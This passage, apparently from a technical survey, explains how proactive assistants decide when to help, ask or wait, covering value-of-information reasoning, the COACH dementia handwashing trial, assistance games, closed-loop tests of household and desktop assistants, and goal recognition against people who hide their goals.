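In Horvitz's basic rule, waiting means leaving the person without help, but in practice a system that waits can watch what happens next and help later. Tang and colleagues call this the option value of waiting and treat Horvitz's thresholds as the special case in which the system decides only once.

Suppose the kettle system is 50% sure that the woman wants tea. Her next step will take her to the tea caddy with probability 0.9 if she wants tea and 0.1 if she doesn't. If she goes to the caddy, the system's confidence that she wants tea rises to 90%, and switching on the kettle is worth 0.92. If she goes elsewhere, it falls to 10%, and leaving her alone is worth 0.96. Both outcomes are equally likely, so watching one more step is worth 0.94, minus any value lost through the delay. Asking immediately is worth 0.85, so the system should keep watching unless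 the delay would lose more than 0.09.

The reason for the uncertainty also matters. *Vision* (2026) gives the example of a home that adjusts the lights by itself if it has often observed what someone likes in the same situation, but only suggests the change the first time the situation arises. The predicted probability may be the same in both cases. Suppose a system estimates a 60% chance that the woman wants tea because it has watched her for a year and she has tea on 60% of mornings. Watching for another month won't help much, but asking her this morning will. If the estimate is based on only a few mornings, more observation could make future guesses much better.

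Some observers can also choose where to look, which is called active goal recognition. In *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition*, Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues (2025) give the example of an observer who can place one sensor on a map to find out which of two places someone is going to. A sensor where the two routes overlap will almost certainly detect the person, but it won't help the observer tell which place they are going to. A sensor on a stretch that belongs to only one route is better.

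For example, suppose the two destinations are equally likely, and the sensor would detect 80% of people going to the first and 5% of people going to the second. If it detects the person, the probability of the first destination rises to 94%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 17%.

When the observer can move around, it has to keep track of where the person might be as well as where they might be going. Let $j_t(s,g)$ be the probability that the person is in state $s$ at time $t$ and has goal $g$. If the observer is in position $u_t$ and receives observation $o_t$, the new probability is:

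$$j_t(s,g)\propto P(o_t\mid s,u_t)\sum_{s'}P(s\mid s',g)\,j_{t-1}(s',g)$$

The sum predicts where someone with each goal would have gone next, and the first factor corrects that prediction using what the observer saw. Seeing nobody is also an observation, and it lowers the probability of every state in which the person would have been visible.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with simulated observers and walkers on grids, with three possible goals. A trial counted as a success if the observer gave the true goal a probability above 50% by the end. In the easiest setting, an observer that used the formula and headed for the walker's most likely position succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 66% for one that searched for the walker and ignored the times it saw nobody. In the hardest setting, the rates were 60% and 16%. A third observer used the formula and planned several moves ahead, but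 succeeded only 30% of the time in the hardest setting, probably because it couldn't plan far enough ahead to find the walker. The simulated walkers ignored the observer, but a person who saw a robot following them might well behave differently.

More certainty about a goal isn't always useful. When the woman filled the kettle in the first section's example, tea and coffee were almost equally likely, but switching on the kettle would help with both. Decision theorists therefore measure the value of information by how much it improves the decision:

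$$\text{VoI}=E_{\text{answer}}\Big[\max_a EU(a\mid\text{answer})\Big]-\max_a EU(a)$$

Suppose the woman always answers truthfully. If the system doesn't ask, its best option at $p=0.50$ is to wait, which is worth 0.80. With her answer it can always do the right thing, which is worth 1, so the information is worth 0.20. In the table of utilities, a question lowers her utility by 0.1 if she wants tea and 0.2 if she doesn't, or 0.15 on average, so the system should ask. At $p=0.87$, the information is worth 0.104 and the question lowers her utility by 0.113 on average, so the system should act without asking. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) explains people's clarifying questions in a similar way, using expected regret, which is how much someone expects to lose by acting without full knowledge.

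A fixed penalty for questions can give poor results because it ignores what is at stake. *PACT* (2026) scores a robot by dividing the share of steps on which it helps correctly by one plus the number of questions per step. A robot that is right on 80% of steps and never asks scores 0.80, while one that is always right but asks a question on every second step scores 0.67. That ranking may suit a robot that passes cutlery, but not one that hands out medicine, where a mistake can do much more harm.

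### COACH: prompting people with dementia

COACH, a system developed in Canada and Scotland, used a camera above the sink to monitor people with dementia as they washed their hands. It had to choose repeatedly between helping and waiting, and it prompted people when they seemed stuck. Its goal was fixed, so the difficulty was judging how far the person had got and whether they needed help.

Hoey, Poupart and colleagues (2009), in *Automated Handwashing Assistance For Persons With Dementia Using Video*, modelled the task as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is a decision process whose state the system can't see directly. COACH estimated five main hidden variables:

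| Hidden variable | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Stage of the task | Eight combinations of dirty, soapy or clean hands, wet or dry hands, and water on or off |
| Current behaviour | Using the soap, at the water, at the tap, at the sink, drying, or away |
| Level of dementia | Three levels, constant over the weeks of the trial |
| Awareness of the task | Three levels, which can change during a wash |
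| Responsiveness | Which kind of prompt works that day, if any |

COACH could do nothing, give a short spoken prompt, give a more detailed one, add a video demonstration, or call the caregiver. Finishing the wash earned a large reward. Prompts had a cost, which was higher for more detailed prompts and for people who were aware of what they were doing. Calling the caregiver was expensive if the person could have managed without. If $b$ is the system's current belief, meaning the probability it gives to each hidden state, the value of that belief is:

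$$V(b)=\max_a\Big[\sum_s b(s)\,r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_o P(o\mid b,a)\,V(b_{a,o})\Big]$$

Here $b_{a,o}$ is the updated belief after action $a$ and observation $o$. This is Bellman's equation with beliefs in place of states. Doing nothing can have the highest value even when the person may need help, because the next few seconds may show whether they do.

In one session, a woman rinsed her hands and began to dry them without using soap. After 31 seconds, COACH gave a short prompt to use the soap, although its estimate of whether the water was on was uncertain. She ignored the prompt, which raised the estimated probability that she needed a detailed one, so COACH played a video at 49 seconds. She ignored that too. COACH then estimated that she was unaware of the task and wouldn't respond to any prompt, and called the caregiver, who pointed at the soap.

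Planning ahead in this way may not have helped much. In simulations, the POMDP received an average reward of 4.8, and a simpler rule that applied hand-set thresholds to the same beliefs received 4.6. The difference was not significant. A system that was always given the true state received 7.9, so uncertainty about the person lowered the reward much more than the choice of rule did.

In *The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing*, Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues (2008) tested the system with six residents of a care home in Toronto. Each washed their hands once every weekday for eight weeks. A caregiver and COACH took turns helping them, two weeks at a time, starting with the caregiver. Their performance improved with COACH, fell when the caregiver returned, and rose again when COACH came back, which suggests that practice alone did not cause the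 improvement.

Five of the six had moderate dementia. With COACH, they did 11% more of the steps without the caregiver's help, and needed about 60% fewer interactions with her (66% in the paper's detailed results). The averages hide large differences between people:

| Participant | Steps without caregiver's help, out of 5 (before → with COACH) | Caregiver interactions per wash (before → with COACH) |
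|---|---|---|
| A, moderate | 4.95 → 5.00 | 0.1 → 0 |
| B, moderate | 5.00 → 5.00 | 0.2 → 0 |
| C, moderate | 4.10 → 5.00 | 2.0 → 0 |
| D, moderate | 3.60 → 4.53 | 4.1 → 1.3 |
| E, moderate | 4.57 → 5.00 | 2.1 → 1.9 |
| F, severe | 0.38 → 1.33 | 15.2 → 15.6 |

"Before" combines both periods without COACH. A and B had little room to improve. E usually skipped the soap and ignored COACH's reminders, though she would follow the same reminder from a person. Nearly all of the reduction in caregiver interactions came from C and D.

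The researchers judged 78% of COACH's actions clinically correct, but about three quarters of those were decisions to stay silent when the person was doing fine. COACH gave 152 unnecessary prompts and 147 correct ones. Most of the unnecessary prompts told people to use the soap, often after they had already washed. COACH's designers had set its estimate to drift back towards "hands not washed" after a while, in case it had wrongly registered that the person had finished. The resulting prompts confused people who took a long time to dry their hands, and one participant told COACH to "shut up".

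Participants followed only 30 of the correct prompts, 25 of them in the moderate group. Over about 100 washes with COACH, that group did roughly 46 more steps without the caregiver's help than expected from their earlier performance, so prompts can directly account for only about half of the improvement. Mihailidis and colleagues suggest that COACH may also have helped by waiting longer than most caregivers would, because people sometimes carried on by themselves after such a pause. The caregiver also stayed outside the room when COACH was on, unless it called her or she saw a problem. The trial never tested her staying outside without COACH, so it can't separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of leaving people alone for longer.

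### Assistance games

The designers of COACH decided what the person should achieve and how much each prompt cost. In an assistance game, the machine has to learn what the person values while helping them. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined it as a game between a human $H$ and a robot $R$ who share one reward function. The reward depends on a parameter $\theta$, which stands for what the human wants. The human knows $\theta$, and the robot starts with only a prior over it. The best pair of policies maximises:

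$$E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,r(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\Big]$$

The robot tries to satisfy the human's preferences without adopting them as its own. If it learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, it should bring them coffee, not want coffee itself. It also has a reason to learn more about the human's preferences, $\theta$, when that would help it act better, so asking and waiting follow from the same goal as acting.

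The human has a reason to teach the robot. In one example, a woman can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each while a robot watches. The robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple $1-\theta$. If $\theta$ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples.

If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that she prefers staples, probably by a lot, and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she made one of each instead, her own items would be worth only 1, but the robot would infer that she values both about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. She would lose 0.02 on her own items and gain 4.1 on the robot's. In the best pair of policies, she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

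Standard IRL would misread her, because it assumes she acts as though the robot weren't there. In simulations with 500 random reward functions, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that robots learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from ones that just earned the most reward. Teaching worked best when the robot assumed moderate rationality. It learned nothing if it assumed random behaviour, and if it assumed perfect behaviour, too many reward functions predicted the same path.

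The best pair of policies requires the two players to agree on what each action means, but a real person may not realise that the robot is learning from them. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares the two ways in which the robot's assumption can be wrong, and proves that it is better for a person to teach a robot that doesn't expect teaching than for a robot to expect teaching from a person who is just doing the task. In the paperclip example, the first mismatch still leads to 50 of each, for a total value of 51. In the second, the woman makes two staples because she slightly prefers them. The robot takes this as a deliberate signal and makes 90 more, for a total value of 46.9.

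### Assistance games with many possible goals

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of policies is equivalent to solving a POMDP for a single decision-maker. This is much easier than solving a general game with hidden information, but it is still hard. For years, researchers solved assistance games with only about ten possible goals.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a version of the building game Minecraft in which an assistant helps someone build a house without seeing the plan. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible arrangements of blocks. Each correct change to the building earns a point and each incorrect one loses a point, whoever makes it.

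A standard reinforcement-learning method failed at this. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build little or nothing. In terms of Horvitz's rule, it always waited, because it never learned to predict the goal well enough for acting to be worthwhile.

AssistanceZero learns to predict and to act separately. A neural network estimates which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. The system then simulates sequences of moves and chooses one that is likely to help, much as DeepMind's earlier program AlphaZero chooses moves in chess. For instance, the assistant can dig out the foundation once the person has marked its outline, but has to wait for more evidence before adding decorations.

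The system also needs a model of how people build. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 sessions and compared several models with the recordings. Models that relied on good planning alone built much faster than people and predicted their actions badly. Those that only imitated people made good predictions, but their small errors accumulated and they built too slowly. The researchers chose a model that combined imitation with planning.

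With this simulated person, AssistanceZero built 26% of the house and reduced the person's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built 3% and saved only four actions. In a study with real players, AssistanceZero averaged 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human.

The assistant also learned from corrections, which makes acting early less risky. When it built the walls too high and the player removed one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the rest. However, blocks are easy to remove, and the researchers knew exactly how to score a house. In many tasks people want help with, mistakes are harder to undo and success is harder to measure.

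Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way, with one model playing a person who has a task in mind and another judging whether the assistant completed it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses an assistance game with language models but without extra training. Its system, REVOIR, lists several guesses about what the user wants and estimates how likely each is. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

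On a set of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did better than a version that always asked. In a separate question-answering test where the user could easily correct a wrong answer, REVOIR often answered at once, because a correction would provide the same information as a question. Models that reasoned without calculating the value of a question didn't adapt this way, and they asked fewer questions the more they reasoned. Language models played the users in these tests, and they may answer questions more patiently and clearly than people do.

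## Testing whether unrequested help helps

Suppose the developers of the kettle system have a month of recordings from the woman's kitchen. They could test the system by playing back a morning it has never seen, stopping at 7:29 and checking whether it predicts that she will fill the kettle at 7:30. Researchers call this offline evaluation, and it works for a system that only makes predictions. If the system also acts on its predictions, it can change what she does, so the recording no longer shows what would happen next. She might make her tea earlier, or pour the hot water away because she wanted juice.

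Closed-loop evaluation tests an assistant on people, or simulated people, who react to what it does. The two kinds of test can give very different results.

### Why recordings mislead

Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, describe two effects that tests on recordings miss. The first is that mistakes lead to more mistakes. If a robot puts the cereal bowl in the wrong cupboard, the kitchen looks less like the ones it learned from, so its next prediction is more likely to be wrong. Suppose it starts out wrong at one step in ten, and each error raises the probability of another by one percentage point. After 90 errors it will be wrong at every step. At the average rate of growth this would take about 230 steps, and Patel and Chernova's formula gives a 95% probability that it happens within about 1,350. In a replay, the robot would keep erring at one step in ten, because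 its mistakes don't change the recorded kitchen.

The proof assumes that nothing lowers the error rate. In a real home, people put things back and the robot can learn from that, so the result shows a danger but doesn't predict that it will happen.

The second effect is that good help changes what people want to do. Someone in a hurry makes scrambled eggs, toast and hash browns every morning. If a robot takes over the toast and hash browns, they may have time for a vegetable omelette instead. Let $V(\pi,g)$ be the value of the robot's policy $\pi$ when the person has goals $g$, and let $H(\pi)$ be the goals they adopt in response to that policy. If $\pi_{\text{off}}$ is the best policy for the recorded goals, then:

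$$\max_\pi V(\pi,H(\pi))\ \ge\ V(\pi_{\text{off}},H(\pi_{\text{off}}))$$

This is true almost by definition, since $\pi_{\text{off}}$ is one of the policies on the left. The practical difficulty is that a recording made without the robot contains no information about $H$.

An assistant that keeps learning also trains on behaviour that its own help has changed. If it puts out a mug every morning, the new recordings will no longer show the woman taking one from the cupboard, and the assistant might wrongly conclude that she has given up tea.

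### A household robot and a person who reacts

Patel and Chernova's study, from September 2026, classifies assistance by how much the robot has to infer. A reactive robot is given the goal and how the person will pursue it, as on an assembly line with a fixed order of work. A collaborative robot is given the goal, such as making breakfast, but has to infer how this person will pursue it. In unprompted assistance, the robot has to infer the goal too, and it may prepare for goals that the person hasn't started on. Their system, GAP (grounding, anticipation and planning), attempts unprompted assistance by moving objects around a simulated home.

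They define a robot's benefit by comparing a day with the robot, $\xi$, to the same day without it, $\xi'$:

$$\text{benefit}=[V(\xi)-V(\xi')]-[C(\xi)-C(\xi')]$$

$V$ is the value of the goals achieved, and $C$ is the effort. A simulation can run the same day with and without the robot, which is impossible with real people. The days without the robot came from HOMER+, a collection of several weeks of routines in three simulated households. The simulated people kept nearly the same goals throughout, so the experiment measured only changes in effort.

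Suppose a person would make 100 moves on their own. The robot makes 30 of them correctly and leaves objects in the wrong place for another 10, while the person makes the other 60 as usual. The robot also makes 12 unwanted moves that the person reverses. Net effort saved is 30 − 12, or 18%, and effort disturbed is 10%. The F1 score counts the 30 moves as successes, the 22 errors as false alarms and the 60 as missed chances:

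$$F_1=\frac{2\times 30}{2\times 30+22+60}=0.42$$

The researchers used two kinds of simulated person. The scripted person follows the recorded routine, skips any move the robot has already made, and fetches misplaced objects when the routine calls for them. The reactive person uses a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to decide whether to leave an object where the robot put it, put it back, or take it straight to where it will be useful.

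They compared GAP with two earlier methods, SLaTe-PRO and STREAK, which learn household routines and predict where objects will go next. Offline, these methods had F1 scores of 0.63 and 0.68. They also compared it with GPT-4o-mini on its own, with up to two weeks of observations in its prompt, and with an "oracle" that had access to the person's future moves.

| Method | Net saved, reactive | Disturbed, reactive | F1, reactive | Net saved, scripted | Disturbed, scripted | F1, scripted |
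|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 2.1% | 18.1% | 0.216 | 16.6% | 11.8% | 0.264 |
| STREAK | −159.9% | 10.6% | 0.002 | 20.3% | 48.3% | 0.296 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | −174.5% | 62.1% | 0.076 | 19.5% | 25.2% | 0.310 |
| GAP | 17.7% | 11.7% | 0.388 | 30.8% | 10.1% | 0.452 |
| Oracle | 44.4% | 8.2% | 0.617 | 51.3% | 8.8% | 0.651 |

With the reactive person, STREAK and the plain language model created far more work than they saved. For every 100 moves the person would have made alone, the person had to make about 160 more with one and 175 more with the other. STREAK's result would probably have been even worse if the researchers hadn't limited it to two moves per time step to keep it from running out of control. Yet STREAK disturbed slightly fewer planned moves than GAP, so it would have looked like the better robot if the researchers had measured only disturbance.

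Scores were lower than in the offline tests partly because of the test itself. Even the oracle scored only 0.617, because it acts one time step ahead and can't help with several moves in quick succession. SLaTe-PRO's 0.216 is therefore about a third of what was achievable.

Whether GAP's help is worthwhile depends on how much effort each disturbance adds, which the researchers left open. With the reactive person, GAP saves 17.7 moves for every 11.7 disturbances, so it reduces total effort if each disturbance adds less effort than 1.5 ordinary moves. For SLaTe-PRO, the limit is about a tenth of a move.

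### How GAP separates goals from actions

GAP starts with a log of moved objects. A language model divides each day into episodes and names the goal of each, such as "cereal or oatmeal breakfast". It merges or renames goals as more days are logged. For each goal, GAP builds a graph of the person's usual object moves, with the probability that one follows another and the typical timing.

During the day, GAP keeps 1,000 guesses about which goals are under way and how far each has progressed, and reweights them after every move the person makes. A neural network trained on the sequence of past goals predicts which goals will come next and when. A planner then lists possible moves and scores each one by whether the earlier steps are complete, whether the time is right, and whether the person has usually kept or reversed that move. If the person rejects a move, GAP becomes less likely to repeat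 it that day.

Suppose the robot puts a bowl on the table at 8:00. A method that predicts actions directly may have no earlier example of a morning when the person didn't fetch a bowl. GAP can mark that step of breakfast as complete, whoever did it, and still predict that the person will need milk and a spoon. The goal also stays the same if the person has oatmeal instead of cereal.

This is a plausible reason for GAP's advantage, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because GAP also learns from rejected moves and the researchers didn't test a version that lacked only the separate goals. The plain language model's poor result shows that GPT-4o-mini's general knowledge was not enough, though a more recent model might do better.

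With the reactive person, about a quarter of GAP's moves prepared for a future goal. Those moves were right 53% of the time, compared with 62% for moves that served the current goal.

Patel and Chernova also used the scripted person to measure the effect of learning from altered days. GAP saved 36.1% of moves when it watched without acting until the last five days, and 30.8% when it acted and retrained throughout. But watching first also led it to disturb more moves, 16.0% rather than 10.1%, presumably because it had no rejections to learn from. Discarding the rejected moves from the training data reduced net savings by 14.3 percentage points and increased disturbances by 19.1.

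### Coco: learning when to speak

A desktop assistant also has to learn from people's reactions. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Coco. A model on the user's computer monitors the screen, describes what the user is doing, infers their immediate goal and decides whether to offer help. If it decides to, a second model prepares the suggestion.

Coco treats engagement with a suggestion as evidence that the timing was right, and dismissal as evidence that it was wrong. If it learned only from these reactions, it could avoid dismissals by saying nothing, and would then receive no more feedback, so it also looks for missed chances to help. When someone repeats the same operation many times, gets stuck or opens a chatbot, Coco looks for an earlier moment when it could have foreseen the need. It corrects its decision for that moment and learns from the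 correction by adjusting the model's weights or revising a written list of rules. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that these missed chances are only guesses, since the person may have preferred to work alone.

The researchers built OSWorld-Persona from recordings of 108 computer tasks so that they could test Coco without collecting private data. A language model, Kimi K2.6, played four users with different attitudes to help and marked when each would want it. Human reviewers checked the moments marked for help. The table shows F1 scores for a small Qwen model, first without learning and then with Coco's written rules. The last column shows the score, calculated from the published counts, for an assistant that offered help at every moment.

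| Simulated user | Moments when help is wanted | No learning | Coco | Always offer help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants automation | 42% | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Delegates eagerly | 81% | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Wants to learn | 4% | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Wants occasional drafts | 13% | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| **Average** | | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

An assistant that always offers help has a higher F1 score than Coco for three of the four users. However, the F1 score does not count the times an assistant is right to stay silent. Accuracy does, and Coco was right at 78% of moments, compared with 35% for always offering help and 65% for never offering it. Learning did help, but the F1 score alone is poor evidence of it.

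Ten people then used Coco for a week in their everyday work. A thumbs-up counted as a success, a thumbs-down or dismissal as a false alarm, and a direct request while Coco was silent as a missed chance. The average F1 score rose from 0.199 to 0.515. Coco scored zero with six of the ten people on the first day, but all six later received suggestions they rated as helpful.

One of the researchers used Coco and examined the rules it learned from that use. By the second day, it had learned that a visible "TODO" often meant help was welcome. By the fifth day, it offered help when the researcher was filling in a TODO, but not when they were only scrolling through the document.

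The week-long test had no comparison group using a version of Coco that didn't learn, so some of the improvement may have come from people getting used to Coco. F1 can also rise without any improvement in the suggestions, because it counts direct requests as misses. With 5 successes, 5 false alarms and 10 direct requests, F1 is 0.40. If the person gives up on Coco and makes only 2 requests, F1 rises to 0.59.

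A dismissal is ambiguous too, because the person may be rejecting the suggestion or its timing. In *Oops, Not Now* (2026), four of ten people playing a game complained that an AI helper interrupted them, but players seldom objected to the advice itself. Several of those who complained liked its explanations when they had asked for them. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) recorded 229 offers of help to programmers over five days. Programmers dismissed 62% of the offers that came just after they had turned down an AI edit, and engaged with 31%. They were more receptive after finishing a piece of code. An assistant that treats every dismissal as a rejection of its advice could stop offering useful help instead of waiting for a better time.

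### How far to trust simulated users

In GAP, STREAK looks useful or disastrous depending on which of the two simulated people is used. Other studies have also found that results depend on the simulator. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested phone assistants on 143 tasks with a simulated user who has to open apps and move between screens as a person would. On 50 of these tasks, GPT-5-mini, playing the user, accepted 79.8% of the proposals from an assistant running Claude 4.5 Sonnet, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet, playing the user, accepted 49.5%.

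The paper concludes that the ranking of assistants stayed the same whichever model played the user, which is mostly true for acceptance but not for completed tasks. With GPT-5-mini as the user, Claude completed 45.5% of tasks and Gemini 3 Flash 35.0%. With a small Qwen model as the user, Gemini completed 44.5% and Claude 36.5%.

Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, trained an assistant on conversations with 1,000 simulated people. Its choice to speak or stay silent matched the user's wishes 88% of the time when GPT-4.1, which had also helped generate the training data, played the user, but 55% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 40% with Llama 3.1. Ratings for the quality of the help were nevertheless highest with Llama as the user. When 34 real people compared responses to illustrated scenarios, they preferred the personalised one 62% of the time.

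Simulated users also differ from people in ways that usually make an assistant look better. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing the same role in 165 customer-service tasks. The models were too cooperative, showed little frustration, and tended to change course quietly when the assistant made a mistake. GAP's simulated person, similarly, never gets angry and switches the robot off. On a 100-point scale of similarity to people, the best model scored 76.0 and GPT-4o-mini, which plays GAP's reactive person, scored 72.1, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. These figures are only a rough guide to how realistic GAP's user is, because moving bowls is a different task from changing a flight.

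Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that tests with simulated users underestimated an assistant's success on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Simulated users were also a worse substitute for speakers of African American and Indian English, so a developer who relied on them might not notice that an assistant worked badly for these speakers.

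### When accepted help is bad for the person

Even if real users replaced the simulated ones, their accepting help would not show that it was good for them. A student who accepted every worked answer an assistant offered would give it an excellent F1 score but might still fail the exam. An assistant that learns from acceptance will also learn to offer more of whatever people accept, which could make the problem worse over time.

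In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026), writers received 1,100 unrequested suggestions and ignored many of them. Several warned that having the AI write text for every suggestion could make them over-reliant and narrow their ideas too early. One deliberately avoided generating text so that the suggestions would deepen the writing. In the Coco study, one participant who was learning new material accepted the assistant's suggestion of quiz questions and kept using them. Coco's score counts a thumbs-up for a quiz the same as one for a finished answer, though the quiz probably does more for learning.

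A week is too short to show whether people lose skills, stop checking the assistant's work or turn it off. Tests with simulated users can't currently show this either. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, compared language models with people who saw the start of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. Even the closest model's reliance rates differed from the human rates by an average of 22.5 percentage points.

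A better test would take the assistant away after people have used it. The COACH handwashing trial did this by alternating between the system and a caregiver. For a desktop assistant, researchers could compare how well people do a task unaided before they start using the assistant and several months later.

### A checklist for judging an assistant

No single score covers all of this. A developer, or someone deciding whether to install such a system, could ask for these measures:

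| Measure | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| Net effort saved | Count the actions the person no longer has to do, subtract those they do to reverse the assistant's mistakes, and divide by what they would have done alone |
| Disturbance | Count interruptions and planned actions that became harder, and report them separately from the savings |
| Missed help | Count later requests, and ask people to mark a replay of their day |
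| Correct silence | Find the share of moments without a need for help when the assistant did nothing |
| Gain over simple rules | Run the same test on assistants that always offer help, never offer it, or never learn |
| Completed help | Check how many accepted offers the assistant carried out correctly |
| Differences between people | Report the results for the worst-served users as well as the average |
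| Dependence on the simulator | Repeat the test with different simulated users, then with real people |
| Lasting use | Follow people for months and record who turns the assistant off, and why |
| Skill without the assistant | Test people unaided before they start using it and again months later |
| Benefit on reflection | Ask people later whether they are glad of the help, and check results they care about, such as an exam mark |

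## Inferring the goals of people who know they are observed

People who know that an assistant learns from their reactions have a reason to change how they react. For example, someone using a desktop assistant such as Coco might dismiss a useful suggestion just to stop similar ones from appearing. Most of the methods described so far would infer from the dismissal that the suggestion wasn't useful.

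*Game-theoretic Goal Recognition Models with Applications to Security Domains* (Ang, Chan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem on a small grid. A walker starts at E3 and wants to reach one of three goals, moving one square at a time and never diagonally.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | | | | | Goal 2 |
| **B** | Goal 1 | | | | |
| **C** | | | | | Goal 3 |
| **D** | | | | | |
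| **E** | | | Start | | |

If the walker takes a shortest route, a first step to the left reveals goal 1. A step to the right leaves goals 2 and 3 possible, and a step up leaves all three possible. If the goals are equally likely and the walker tosses a coin whenever two directions both lead along a shortest route, an observer who guesses the goal after the first step will be right half the time.

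### When the person gains from hiding

Now suppose the walker is a thief and the observer is a guard. If the guard guesses correctly, the guard gains 10 points and the thief loses 10. For each step the thief takes beyond the shortest route, the thief loses 1 point and the guard gains 1, because the guard has more time to prepare. The game is zero-sum because one side's gain is always the other's loss.

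The thief's best strategy is to step up, whatever the goal. This doesn't lengthen the journey and gives the guard no information, so the guard is right only a third of the time. The guard can't do better, and can guarantee that rate by guessing at random.

The guard has to guess unpredictably even after a step to the left, which looks like clear evidence of goal 1. If the guard always guessed goal 1 after that step, a thief heading for goal 2 or 3 could go left first. The thief would lose 2 by taking the detour, compared with an expected loss of 3.3 from stepping up.

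In the full model, the guard chooses a goal to protect at every step, and the thief can't see which. Let $f_\theta(s)$ be the probability that the guard protects goal $\theta$ when the thief is on square $s$. If $q$ is the value of a correct guess and $d$ the penalty for a step, a thief with goal $\theta$ loses $d+q\,f_\theta(s)$ on average at each step. The thief therefore looks for the route with the smallest expected total loss, treating a higher chance of a correct guess like extra distance.

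The guard chooses the probabilities $f$ to make that cheapest route as expensive as possible, averaged over the goals. If $V(\theta,s)$ is the thief's expected cost from square $s$ onwards, the guard maximises the average of $V$ at the start, subject to:

$$V(\theta,s)\le d+q\,f_\theta(s)+V(\theta,s')\quad\text{for every square }s'\text{ next to }s$$

with $V=0$ at the goal. This is a linear program, so a computer can solve it quickly. The solution assumes that the guard considers only where the thief is now, and ignores the route the thief took to get there. Ang and colleagues leave open whether a guard with a memory could do better.

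### Changing the environment so that goals show sooner

An observer who controls the environment can also make goals easier to recognise. Sarah Keren and colleagues introduced this approach, goal recognition design, in 2014. They measure an environment by its worst-case distinctiveness, which *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) defines as the length of the longest series of steps that could begin a best plan for either of two goals. A lower number is better for the observer.

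On the grid above, the number is 4, because every shortest route to goal 3 is also the start of a shortest route to goal 2. Ang and colleagues reduce it to 2 by blocking three moves: up from the start, right from C4 and up from C5. A walker heading for goal 2 or 3 can still go right to E4 and up to D4 without revealing which goal it is, but must then go up for goal 2 or right for goal 3. The shortest route to each goal stays the same length, so an honest walker loses only some choice of route.

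The measure assumes that people take the best route. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) extends the approach to people who don't, and considers opening blocked squares as well as blocking open ones.

It also assumes that people aren't hiding their goals. When walkers take shortest routes, blocking the step up from the start raises an observer's accuracy after one step from 50% to 67%. In the game with the thief, the new layout doesn't improve the guard's guesses, which are still right only a third of the time. A thief heading for goal 1 now steps right, taking a two-step detour to look like the others, and the guard benefits only from the delay this causes.

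On a larger grid, where the guard guessed at every step, redesign helped more. With two equally likely targets and 10 points for each correct guess, the guard's expected score was 30.0. When the guard could also put a penalty of 10 on each of three moves, the score rose to 43.3, though that can include penalties as well as points for correct guesses.

### Measuring deception

Masters and Sardina (2017), in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, study how someone can hide their destination from an observer. In their example, a convoy is escorting someone to one of five places while an assassin's controller watches. They call a step truthful if the observer, after seeing it, thinks the real goal is more likely than any other. All other steps are deceptive, either because they make a false goal look more likely than the real one ("showing the false") or because they leave the real goal and another looking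 equally likely ("hiding the real").

They measure a route's deception in three ways. Magnitude is how wrong or unsure the observer is at each step. Density is higher when the route has fewer truthful steps. Extent is how close the person is to the goal at the last deceptive step. The table applies these measures to three routes to goal 1 on the original grid. The observer uses the softmax rule with β = 1 and counts the extra steps each goal would require.

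| Route to goal 1 | Total steps | Probability of goal 1 after first step | Truthful steps | Distance from goal at last deceptive point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left 2, up 3 | 5 | 79% | 5 | 5 |
| Up 3, left 2 | 5 | 33% | 2 | 2 |
| Right 1, up 3, left 3 | 7 | 6% | 2 | 2 |

The second route hides the goal for three of its five steps and is no longer than the first. The third route misleads the observer more strongly at the start, but it is two steps longer and doesn't keep the goal hidden any closer to the end.

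No route could do better on that last measure. Masters and Sardina show that a goal can have a radius within which every step is truthful. If $c$ is the shortest distance between two places, $s$ the start, $g$ the real goal and $g'$ any other goal, the radius on this grid is:

$$\min_{g'}\ \tfrac12\big[c(g,g')+c(s,g)-c(s,g')\big]$$

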